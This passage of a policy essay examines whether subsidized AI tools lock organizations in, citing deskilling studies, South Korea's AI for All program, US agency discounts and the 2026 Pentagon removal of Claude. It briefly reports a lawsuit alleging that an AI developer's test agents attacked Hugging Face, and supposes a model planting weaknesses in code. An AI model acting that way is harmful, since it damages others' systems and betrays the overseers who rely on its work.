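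Both governments only raised the price of gasoline, and drivers could still buy it the next day. If a government withdrew AI agents over a safety flaw, offices could not get them back by paying more. Money would still help offices hire caseworkers, but it would do little where no trained people were available. Withdrawing the agents could also be politically easier than raising fuel prices, because some of the people who had benefited from them would fear the flaw and want them gone.

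### Two reasons to keep paying

Suppose two benefits offices keep their agents at full price after a subsidy ends. One had doubted that agents were any good and learned otherwise. The other has lost the ability to work without them. (The values are invented.)

| | Agents, at full price | Unaided work before the subsidy | Unaided work now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office that learned | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Office that lost its alternative | 8 | 10 | 6 |

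Each office is better off by 2 if it keeps paying, and their bills look the same, but only the second is locked in. If a safety flaw forced both to give up their agents, the first would return to its starting point of 10, while the second would drop to 6. An office can also have both a good product and a serious problem with withdrawal, as it would if its agents were worth 12 and its unaided work had fallen to 6.

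The trials show that a temporary subsidy can teach people what a product is worth, so continued use after the subsidy ends is weak evidence of lock-in. Lock-in is very unlikely to explain the bed-net result, because a family that stops using a net can sleep as it did before. However, the trials involved products that do little to weaken people's ability to manage without them.

Purchases by people who never had the subsidy, such as the Mozambican farmers who lost the lottery, are better evidence. Even this evidence is ambiguous for AI agents, since an office might buy them at full price only because its software vendor and the local college no longer support anything else. A more direct check would be to have some offices work without agents for a week before the subsidy starts and again after it ends. If they decide as many claims the second time, and decide them just as well, they can still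 work without agents, even if they prefer to use them.

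## Studies of how people work after AI is taken away

In late 2021, four endoscopy centers in Poland began using an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The system ran on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before an AI system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The study covered 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in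 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though its true size could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. In January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening program, and the centers used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each inspection, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long inspections took.

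The two groups of patients also differed. Doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over and in 15 percent of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell by ten percentage points, the detection rate would fall by about two points without any change in skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the drop remained. But they didn't know why 37 percent of the patients had come for an examination, so they could not fully adjust for that. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary by a Stanford gastroenterologist, treats such differences as a major concern.

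*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which is hard to explain if they had lost skill. This objection seems weaker, because advanced adenomas are usually large and a less attentive doctor would still see most of them.

Even with the AI running, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors' unaided work, used as the comparison, had already got worse. A change in the patients would also have lowered the later detection rates, both with and without AI.

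The doctors are unlikely to have forgotten much, because most had decades of experience and they still did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived. If AI did cause the drop, they probably paid less attention when they worked without it, which is roughly how Budzyń and colleagues interpret the result. Attention might come back much faster than forgotten knowledge.

If randomly chosen centers had received the AI first, comparing them with the others would have helped to identify the cause, because the suspension of screening would have affected both groups. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that the doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, and recommended regular periods with the AI off to keep unaided skills in use. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating"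 and asked for better trials.

### What happened when Norwegian doctors lost the AI

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then with it completely withdrawn. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across, so the rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

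| Share of examinations with a finding | Poland, 19 experienced doctors | Norway, 6 experienced doctors | Norway, 7 less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, while using it on other days | 22.4% | – | – |
| Without AI, after its removal | – | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did clearly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, though, the data are also consistent with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could hide a loss, and two of them did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. There was also no comparison group that never had the AI.

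Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone, since the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. That would make withdrawal easier, but the Norwegian trial can't confirm it. Nobody tested the trial's doctors without AI during the middle phase, so there is no evidence that their unaided performance had dropped. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it and may never have relied on it.

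The skill-erosion models depend heavily on how fast people recover, yet the time they give for regaining half the lost skill can be as short as three and a half weeks or as long as 2.3 years. Two months after losing AI, a person would have regained about 82 percent of the lost skill at the faster rate and 5 percent at the slower one. Researchers could easily tell these rates apart by testing people unaided just before the removal and every few weeks afterwards, but neither colonoscopy study did this.

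### Skills that people never learned

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as in principle the easiest kind of harm to remedy, because people can resume the practice they gave up. Someone who never had the skill has to be taught from the beginning. A recent name for this problem is "never-skilling", which is also the title of a piece in The Next Web. Most experiments on AI and skill involve people learning something new, so they can't show that experts forget.

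The best-known study took place at a large Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute math sessions covering roughly 15 percent of the semester's material. Some practiced with textbooks and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints instead of solutions. They then took an exam without AI.

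Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than the textbook group but 17 percent worse on the exam, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of such experiments. Those with the hint-giving version did 127 percent better than the textbook group in practice and about as well on the exam. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, who ran the trial, conclude in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025) that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The trial covers one school and material that was new to the students, so it is weak evidence about a caseworker with twenty years of practice.

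In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a programming library that none of them had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. On a quiz without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the work. The gap reported in the paper itself is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The assisted group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the unassisted engineers had run into more errors and had to fix them.

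Within the assisted group, the four engineers who had the AI write everything averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the two high scorers may just have been more curious. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people learned in their first hour with the library, not what they would know after a year.

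Other trials have mixed results. In one that Fan describes, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised the unaided test scores of 211 participants by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who used the assistant to explain concepts benefited most, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. Barcaui tested 120 people 45 days after they had studied a topic. Those who had used an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

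Better-designed AI tools seem to prevent much of the harm, but it is less clear that they leave people more skilled than if they had never used AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that made users think about when to hand a problem to the AI. Those users later did about as well on an unaided test as people who had worked without AI.

At the benefits office, caseworkers who never learned to decide claims unaided could become a bigger problem than those who have forgotten how. If a tenth of the caseworkers leave each year, about 35 percent of those who once decided claims unaided will still be there after ten years. The replacements for those who left will have trained alongside AI agents and may never have decided a claim on their own.

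### Giving up sooner

Some experiments do test a skill that adults already have. Grace Liu and colleagues ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in total for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In the first, participants solved twelve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, and then everyone continued without it. According to Nachez, in *Helped by GPT-5, Then Left to Their Own Devices*, people who had just lost the assistant solved 57 percent of the remaining problems, compared with 73 percent for the others. They were also nearly twice as likely to skip a problem.

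In the first comparison, Liu and colleagues tried to exclude people who could not do basic fractions, but those in the AI group could pass the check by letting the assistant answer. The second experiment addressed this problem. Fan's review reports harm across the series, mostly among participants who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

Twelve problems is too short a time to forget fractions, so the participants had probably stopped expecting to work hard, as the Polish doctors may have done. People who are only out of the habit might recover within days, but a government could mistake a bad first week for permanent damage and restore the AI. After ten years of use, it could make the opposite mistake and expect everyone to recover as quickly as people who had used an assistant for a few minutes.

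Further short experiments point in different directions:

- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, against 3.86 for people who had not asked. They had chosen whether to ask, so the slower solvers may simply have wanted more help.
- *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomized experiment that found no harm after the AI was gone and a modest benefit for less educated participants. The follow-up questions came immediately and concerned the task they had just done.
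- In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a game with AI help were no reliably better or worse without it than people who had never had help. They nevertheless rated their own unaided play more highly.

In the game experiment, the people who did best with AI also tended to do worse without it. The correlation is only moderate (−0.31 among 97 people), but it suggests that an office shouldn't judge how well it could work without agents by how well its staff work with them or how confident they feel.

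### People who refuse to work without AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had trouble finding people willing to work without AI when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced software developers (METR, 2026). The 57 developers in its study listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they left some tasks off the list because they didn't want to do them without AI. Other developers declined to join the study, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

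METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour in an earlier study to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. But METR thinks the main reason people declined was that developers now expect more from AI.

People can be unwilling to work without AI and still be able to. One developer told METR about avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Someone whose skills were intact would make the same choice. The measured gains were much smaller. Developers from the earlier study took about 18 percent less time with AI, and the data are also consistent with no gain. But METR's estimate leaves out the tasks and people for which AI may help most.

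The reluctance still matters for a withdrawal, because people may keep using AI after being told to stop. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After explicit warnings, about 25 percent still did. The researchers moved to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. A government that withdrew AI agents over a safety flaw would also have to check whether staff were still using AI, especially if they could reach a similar model on their phones.

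Surveys add little to these studies. HR Dive (2026) reports that half of the employees surveyed by the technology firm GoTo felt too dependent on AI at work. A smaller share thought they couldn't function without it, but nobody tested whether they could.

### Years of use, whole offices and agents

Forty-five days is a long follow-up in this field, but a benefits office might lose its AI agents after five or ten years of use. The closest match in length of use is a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system, not based on AI, for more than a decade. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that when their firm took the system away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This study gives stronger evidence than the short experiments that people lose skills they haven't used for years. But it covers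 only one group of accountants, and someone who has forgotten a routine task may need only a week to relearn it.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI. It reports that early gains hid "intuition rust", a gradual dulling of expert judgment. But a study of people working with AI can't establish how well they would do after losing it, or how soon they would improve.

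Evidence from large populations is also thin. Fan describes data on 3.2 million interactions from an online learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve, and their scores fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. Many other things changed over the same period, and Fan concludes that no existing study can show whether AI is eroding skills across a population.

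Nearly all the experiments used assistants, not agents. The Polish doctors still guided the camera and examined the bowel themselves, and even the engineers who delegated most had to ask for the code and paste it in. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using agents, because people would no longer have to work out what to ask. METR's developers used agents, but METR timed their work and didn't test their skills.

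A test of individuals also leaves out much of what an office needs. Someone has to divide up the applications, train new hires and know who to call when the tax records are wrong. Even if an office keeps 20 caseworkers who can all pass an exam on the benefit rules, none of them might remember how to process 1,000 applications a day without AI agents.

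## Subsidized AI programs now under way

AI for All, the South Korean service that opens on December 15, comes closest so far to the universal subsidy in the models. It will give about 51 million residents free, unlimited access. According to *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026), an analysis from the Korea Economic Institute of America, no other country has tried anything on this scale. In the United States, AI companies instead offer discounts to public agencies, and the first round of discounts has already expired.

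### AI for All

The science ministry chose consortia led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao from six applicants in August 2026. The applicants' presentations were scored out of 100, with 50 points for accessibility and a strategy for winning users and 30 for quality, stability and security, Kim Dong-won reported in *전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다* (2026). Kakao aims for 5 million monthly users by December and 10 million by the end of 2027, according to Nam.

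This year the state is supplying 512 Nvidia B200s, chips that run AI models. The top-ranked consortium gets 256 and the other two get 128 each, according to *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작* (Ahn and Jung, 2026), though the ministry has not published the ranking. *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026) reports that from 2027 the state will also cover part of the cost of serving the whole country. The ministry had not said how large a part when it announced its choice of consortiums. The program runs through 2030, according to *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (Stan, 2026).

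Some users may have to pay for an agent before then, while still using a chatbot for free. Basic functions must stay free, but agents need more computing as they take on more work, so the ministry will let the companies seek revenue as long as this doesn't harm the service's public purpose.

The running costs are uncertain for the same reason. In *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (2026), Nam estimated how many people the processors could serve. One B200 processor can produce about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second with a medium-sized model. If each person asks four questions a day, each answer takes 500 tokens, and peak demand is six times the average, 256 processors can serve about 18.4 million people a day. All 512 could serve about 37 million, more than the 23 million Koreans who use generative AI now.

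If each person's agent used 50,000 tokens a day (an invented figure) instead of 2,000, the same 512 processors could serve only about 1.5 million people. Larger models would reduce the number further, and SK Telecom plans to rely mainly on one with 688 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the model in Nam's estimate. The government can probably keep its promise of unlimited use for short conversations, but the promise will be much harder to keep for agents, which people are more likely to come to depend on.

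### Less dependence on foreign companies

One official aim of the project is to make Koreans less reliant on foreign AI services, whose owners can raise their fees or shut them down, as Koh (2026) explains in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, an article on the government's website. President Lee Jae-myung has also cited national security and the risk of data leaks. At least half of the AI models in each service must be Korean, and at least 30 percent must be Korean models from other companies. Foreign models may make up no more than 20 percent, according to Seo (2026) in *이통3사·카카오 '모두의 AI' 출사표*.

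The ministry estimates that 21 million of the 23 million Koreans who use generative AI use only the free versions of foreign services such as ChatGPT and Gemini. If they switch to AI for All, the country will depend less on American companies but just as much on AI. The program will increase dependence on AI only if it brings in some of the other 28 million residents, or if existing users start handing over tasks they now do themselves.

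The rules on models should make it easier to switch suppliers later, because each consortium has to run competing companies' models from the start. But the consortia have picked some of the same models. Nam lists Motif Technologies' Motif 3 in both SK Telecom's and KT's plans, and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 in both SK Telecom's and Kakao's. A flaw in Motif 3 would affect two of the three national services at once. Both could move work to their other models, unless those had the same flaw.

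Koreans would still have free AI if the state stopped paying. The internet company Naver stayed out of the project, reportedly because the returns looked small relative to the investment, and it already provides free AI on its own platforms. The foreign companies' free versions would presumably remain available too.

### Agents that file the paperwork

SK Telecom's agents will log in to official services for their users, submit applications and make payments. They will also issue 83 kinds of official certificate, including proof of residence, through links to the government's online portal and an identity app. KT plans an optional memory that tracks a user's interests, schedule and unfinished tasks, which would make its service harder to leave.

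If the ministry had to suspend these agents, the harm would depend mostly on how well the older ways of getting services still worked. People who can still use the portal or visit a local office can get a certificate without an agent. Older people who struggle with apps, for whom SK Telecom is offering agents by phone and text message, would face the same difficulties they face now. Suspension would do much more harm if the government had closed counters or neglected the portal because agents were handling most requests. Neither step is part of the subsidy, and a government could rule out both in advance at modest cost.

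People may also decline to use the service. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet that the service's technology was almost 90 percent as good as foreign companies' paid services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). In August Kim Dong-hwan, who heads the Korean AI company 42Maru, thought the domestic models were not yet good enough to compete. The government is considering vouchers and a "data dividend" to attract users, according to Edaily's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격* (2026). The dividend, which President Lee suggested, would give people economic benefits for sharing records of how they use AI. That would amount to paying people to use the service, and it could lead to the kind of empty use that a query quota produced at the Chinese medical-device company.

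The ministry will need better evidence than user numbers to find out whether the agents do harm. According to the Korea Economic Institute's analysis, South Korea still has to build the capacity to evaluate how these systems affect hiring, credit and public services. A nationwide launch on one day also rules out the comparisons a staged subsidy would allow. South Korea does have an AI safety institute and a general AI law in force that imposes risk-management duties on AI in public services. The ministry's agreements with the consortia may set out how to suspend an agent, but the conditions Kim Dong-won and Nam describe concern models, reach and funding.

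### From one dollar to half price

In August 2025 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, announced that any agency could use ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, for a year for $1. The offer also included 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models (GSA, 2025). Competitors soon made similar offers. Anthropic's terms were much the same, Google and xAI charged less than 50 cents, and Microsoft gave away its Copilot assistant for a year, according to Jung Seung-pil (2026) in *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로*.

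MeriTalk reported that OpenAI's one-dollar price ended on September 30, 2026. Anthropic's and Google's agreements were due to expire at the same time, according to *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026). Under OpenAI's new offer, agencies pay no license fee, which is normally $15 per user per month, and half the usual price for what they use, with no minimum purchase. State, local and tribal governments can get the same terms, which makes about 23 million public employees eligible. The offer lasts 27 months, from October 1, 2026, to the end of 2028, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026).

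The new offer is generous compared with ordinary prices but a steep rise from one dollar. Take an agency with 10,000 employees who each use $20 worth of AI a month at list price. (The usage figure is invented.)

| Terms | Yearly bill |
|---|---|
| One-dollar offer | $1 |
| Half-price offer | $1.2 million |
| Ordinary price, with license fee | $4.2 million |

Each agency has to find this money in its own budget, so October 2026 tested whether a year of almost free AI makes agencies willing to pay. The published figures can't yet show the result, because they predate the end of the old price and count everyone with access to AI, whether or not they used it. OpenAI reports that more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT, and GSA says all its AI deals together reach roughly 3.5 million people. Figures on how much agencies bought in the first months after October 1 would be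 far more informative.

Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing service, said that agencies had wanted to try AI before committing to a long purchasing process, and that paying for use was the natural next step now that they were making it part of their regular work. This fits the explanation that a temporary subsidy teaches people what a product is worth, as it did with bed nets. It fits equally well with OpenAI having sold cheaply at first to gain customers who would find it hard to leave. The new price doesn't yet look like an attempt to charge captive customers more, because it is still well below list price and agencies can stop ordering at any time, but January 2029 will be a better test.

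At the rate of skill loss in Caosun and Aral's example, an employee who handed an entire task to AI on the first day of the 27-month offer would lose about half their skill at it by the last day. Nobody has measured that rate in government offices, and most employees will hand over only parts of their work.

### Chat windows and built-in AI

OpenAI's own examples suggest that the effects of withdrawal could vary widely. Georgia's Department of Revenue used to need up to two weeks to digitize a tax form and now needs 15 minutes. Without AI, it would presumably go back to two weeks, which might be tolerable for a few forms a year. *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) reports that linguists in Minnesota use ChatGPT to draft translations, which they then check, and finish in less than 48 hours work that used to take weeks. Because the state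 still employs people who know both languages and work on the texts every day, it could still produce translations without AI, but more slowly.

OpenAI (2026) told government buyers that the US offer also covers Codex, its coding agent, and the API, which lets an agency's own software send work to a model. An agency can stop using a chat tool in a day, and its staff will complain but go back to working without it. If its case-management system calls a model to read each application, cutting the connection also stops the processing of applications. The same half-price offer covers both kinds of use, so no one could tell from an agency's bill which kind it had.

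Under an agreement announced on December 4, 2026, California's state and local agencies get the same prices, again with no minimum number of users and no minimum spending. The deal includes API access for building AI into public services, and its intended uses include document processing and case management, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Signs Statewide Deal to Bring ChatGPT Enterprise to California's Public Servants*. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* promises, among other benefits, faster processing of government applications, which is the work the hypothetical benefits office does.

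California had already agreed a half-price deal with Anthropic for Claude in the summer. An agency that signs up for both can keep one as a fallback for the other. This is one of the cheapest ways to make switching suppliers easier, adding little cost because neither charges for unused capacity.

The state signed with OpenAI weeks after its attorney general sued the company. The suit alleges that OpenAI's test agents caused an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the company misled the public about its testing. Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so the two can pursue different policies. Although the suit is not about ChatGPT Enterprise, the state made a supplier's products cheaper for its agencies while accusing that supplier of a serious safety failure. Officials who want to use a product may hold back only if they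 see evidence of a flaw in the product itself.

### A task where only one side would stop

OpenAI also subsidizes cyber defense. It offers its Daybreak Blue service at half price to every verified government body, and has committed $1 billion worldwide to subsidized access, training and other support for people who defend important computer systems.

If a water company's security team gives up AI, attackers will still have theirs, leaving the team worse off than it was before anyone had AI. Skilled staff would reduce the harm but could not remove it. The benefits office doesn't face this problem, although its applicants would wait longer if it gave up its AI agents. Cyber defense is therefore more likely to become locked in than most office work. The discount matters relatively little here, since defenders would need AI even at full price. A flaw in the defenders' own AI is also more dangerous,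 because they would be reluctant to turn it off.

### What the terms say about leaving

| | AI for All | US one-dollar offer | US half-price offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The state and the companies | Almost entirely OpenAI | Each agency, at half the usual usage price |
| Period | December 15, 2026, through 2030 | One year, ended September 30, 2026 | October 1, 2026, to December 31, 2028 |
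| After expiry | Undecided | Half-price offer | Undecided |
| Links to official systems | Certificates, applications and payments | Offer covered ChatGPT Enterprise | Agencies can build links through the API |
| Commitment for users | None | $1 per agency | None |

An American agency isn't contractually committed to buying anything, so it can stop using the service the day it learns of a flaw and owe only for past use. That removes the contractual obstacle to switching but leaves a larger one, which is having the staff and software to do the work another way. When they announced the offer, neither OpenAI nor GSA said what would happen if a safety problem forced them to suspend the service, such as how much notice agencies would get or whether an earlier model would remain available.

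OpenAI must also give GSA data on use and cost savings, and the two will review progress after a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). The review will come early enough to correct mistakes. But an agency that had dismissed the people who used to do the work would also report high use and large savings. GSA could learn much more by asking each agency how long it would take to resume its most important tasks without AI.

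A contract clause that GSA proposed in June 2026 would require the supplier to pay reasonable costs of decommissioning an AI system, up to a limit, if the government ended the contract because the supplier had failed to fix a breach after written notice. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), this applies only to breaches of the government's "unbiased AI principles", which require a model to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and not favor an ideology. The requirement might therefore not cover an agent that damaged other computer systems, though it might well cover a model that deceived its users.

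GSA's first draft, from March, also called for open data formats and interfaces so that agencies could switch suppliers more easily. The OpenAI deal includes GSA's "AI terms and conditions", but it is unclear from GSA's announcement whether those terms include any version of this clause.

### Prices and costs

A company can halve its price without selling below cost. Suppose a task costs an agency $1 at list price and 50 cents with the discount. If OpenAI spends 30 cents on computing, it has 20 cents left toward salaries, research and training new models. It could then keep the discount for many years, and agencies would have no price shock to fear. If the computing costs 70 cents, OpenAI loses 20 cents on every task and would eventually have to raise the price or find cheaper computing.

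The size of a discount is therefore a poor measure of the size of a subsidy. GSA credits its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings, or $400 for each of 3.5 million employees, presumably measured against what the agencies would otherwise have paid. The offers almost certainly cost the AI companies less than that, because unused accounts require hardly any computing. Similarly, the waived license fee for a million users would come to $180 million a year at list price, but most of the cost of serving them arises only when they make requests.

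Nam's capacity estimate gives a rough computing cost for South Korea. Assuming a B200 rents for $4 an hour, 512 of them would cost about $18 million a year, or about 50 cents per person for 37 million people asking four short questions a day. Agents using 50,000 tokens a day would cost about $12 per person per year, and a model ten times as expensive to run would raise that to about $120. These figures exclude staff, model development and links to official systems.

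A free chatbot that costs 50 cents per user a year to run hardly needs a subsidy, since a company could cover that with a little advertising. Withdrawing public money would do little to reduce its use. It could reduce the use of agents more, because a bill of $120 a year could persuade many people to go back to filling in their own forms. But people willing to give up an agent to save $120 probably did not depend on it much.

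How customers react to higher prices also depends on their alternatives. In the small survey of paying ChatGPT customers, most of those who would leave their plan over a price rise expected to keep using AI. Federal agencies faced a far larger increase in October, while competing suppliers offered discounts. Anthropic, for instance, offers US governments 40 percent off Claude, according to Constantin. An agency that found ChatGPT too expensive could move its work to Claude and remain just as dependent on AI.

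### What executives expect

In an IBM survey of 1,000 executives, 71 percent expected that switching AI suppliers would be difficult. IBM has an interest in this result, because companies that fear being tied to one supplier are more likely to buy the software and consulting it sells for combining models from several.

The executives were also making a prediction. Someone who has never moved a company's data and instructions to another supplier may overestimate the work, particularly as agents become able to do more of it, or may underestimate it by overlooking connections that turn up only during the move.

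Even an accurate prediction about suppliers would be a poor guide to how well a company could work without AI. If a company moved work among three suppliers every day, its executives could truthfully say that switching was easy, even if nobody there could still do the work without AI.

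## Cases in which AI systems in use were removed

By late February 2026, Anthropic had spent about six months offering its AI model Claude to US agencies for one dollar. On February 27, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave agencies like the Defense Department six months to phase it out, according to Ma (2026) in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*.

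The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a type of measure previously aimed at foreign companies such as Huawei. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the orders in March. In August, it ruled that they unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing the government (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation made under another law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

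### Civilian agencies

Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of the order, and everyone at the Treasury had lost access by the end of the following week. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told staff to block it with firewalls.

Several of these agencies had little to lose by removing Claude. The Office of Personnel Management was still testing it, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. About 100 Treasury engineers who had been using Anthropic's products to write code moved to tools from OpenAI and Google, and a spokesman said the change had "proceeded easily". The State Department's internal chatbot, which thousands of staff use, already ran on several companies' models, so officials could remove Claude and keep the chatbot.

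The Department of Health and Human Services, which had accepted the one-dollar offer, immediately cut off its employees' direct access to Claude but waited for more guidance before deciding what to do about applications built on the model. Meanwhile, it asked its divisions to find out what depended on Claude and what could replace it. An agency that already had this information could have acted faster.

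These removals count against the idea that a nearly free offer is enough to lock an agency in. But six months is a short time for skills to fade or for an agency to let staff go, and the agencies could turn to other AI. The removals also ended early, when GSA (2026) restored Claude to its own services and purchasing lists after the court suspended the orders. By April 6 federal workers were learning that they could log in again (Swift, 2026, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*).

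### What the Pentagon used Claude for

The Pentagon had much more to replace. Until about the time of the order, Claude was the only AI model authorized on its classified networks. It was part of Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that military staff use to analyze intelligence and select targets. Claude was mainly used to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports, according to a source cited in the CBS News article *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day during the war with Iran, and that AI was doing work that used to take days.

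The Pentagon's leaders seem to have recognized this dependence only in January 2026. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic described the question as routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took it as a warning that the company might cut off access. He told Hegseth what could happen if the software failed or refused a request in the next fight. Michael called it "a whoa moment for the whole leadership" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

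*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in Scientific American, cites a source close to Palantir as saying that another model can be installed in minutes. Rebuilding what people have built around the old one takes much longer. Palantir had used Anthropic's coding agent to create prompts and workflows for Maven, and would have to redo parts of its software. Every replacement also needed security approval. In Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude*, Joe Saunders, who runs the security contractor RunSafe, estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

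Changing models could also make work less safe for a while, even if the switch is made for safety reasons and the new model is better. Staff who have worked with Claude for months know which of its answers to double-check. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-rely on machines, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

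### Users who waited for the order to go away

Reuters reported in March that some military staff were slow to replace Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows, and that developers did not want to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline. Dixit's model predicts such delay when leaving is expensive and the reason for leaving may soon disappear. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this".

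Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies build on one another's products, so a firm may not know that an application it bought sends requests to Anthropic. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors about three weeks to report all uses and another month to remove them, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

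Code written by a model remains in use after the model is removed. Trade associations for government contractors complained that they had no clear guidance on products containing work done with Anthropic's help. In a contract dispute, the remaining code is mostly a legal nuisance. But if people suspected a model of planting weaknesses in software, they would have to check or rewrite everything it had produced, which could take far longer than switching it off.

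A Pentagon memo of March 6 allowed exemptions from the ban on Claude for critical national security work with "no viable alternative", as Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*. Units also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Such exemptions make a ban easier to carry out, but they leave the suspect system in use in the work that is hardest to do without it.

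### Seven months to change supplier

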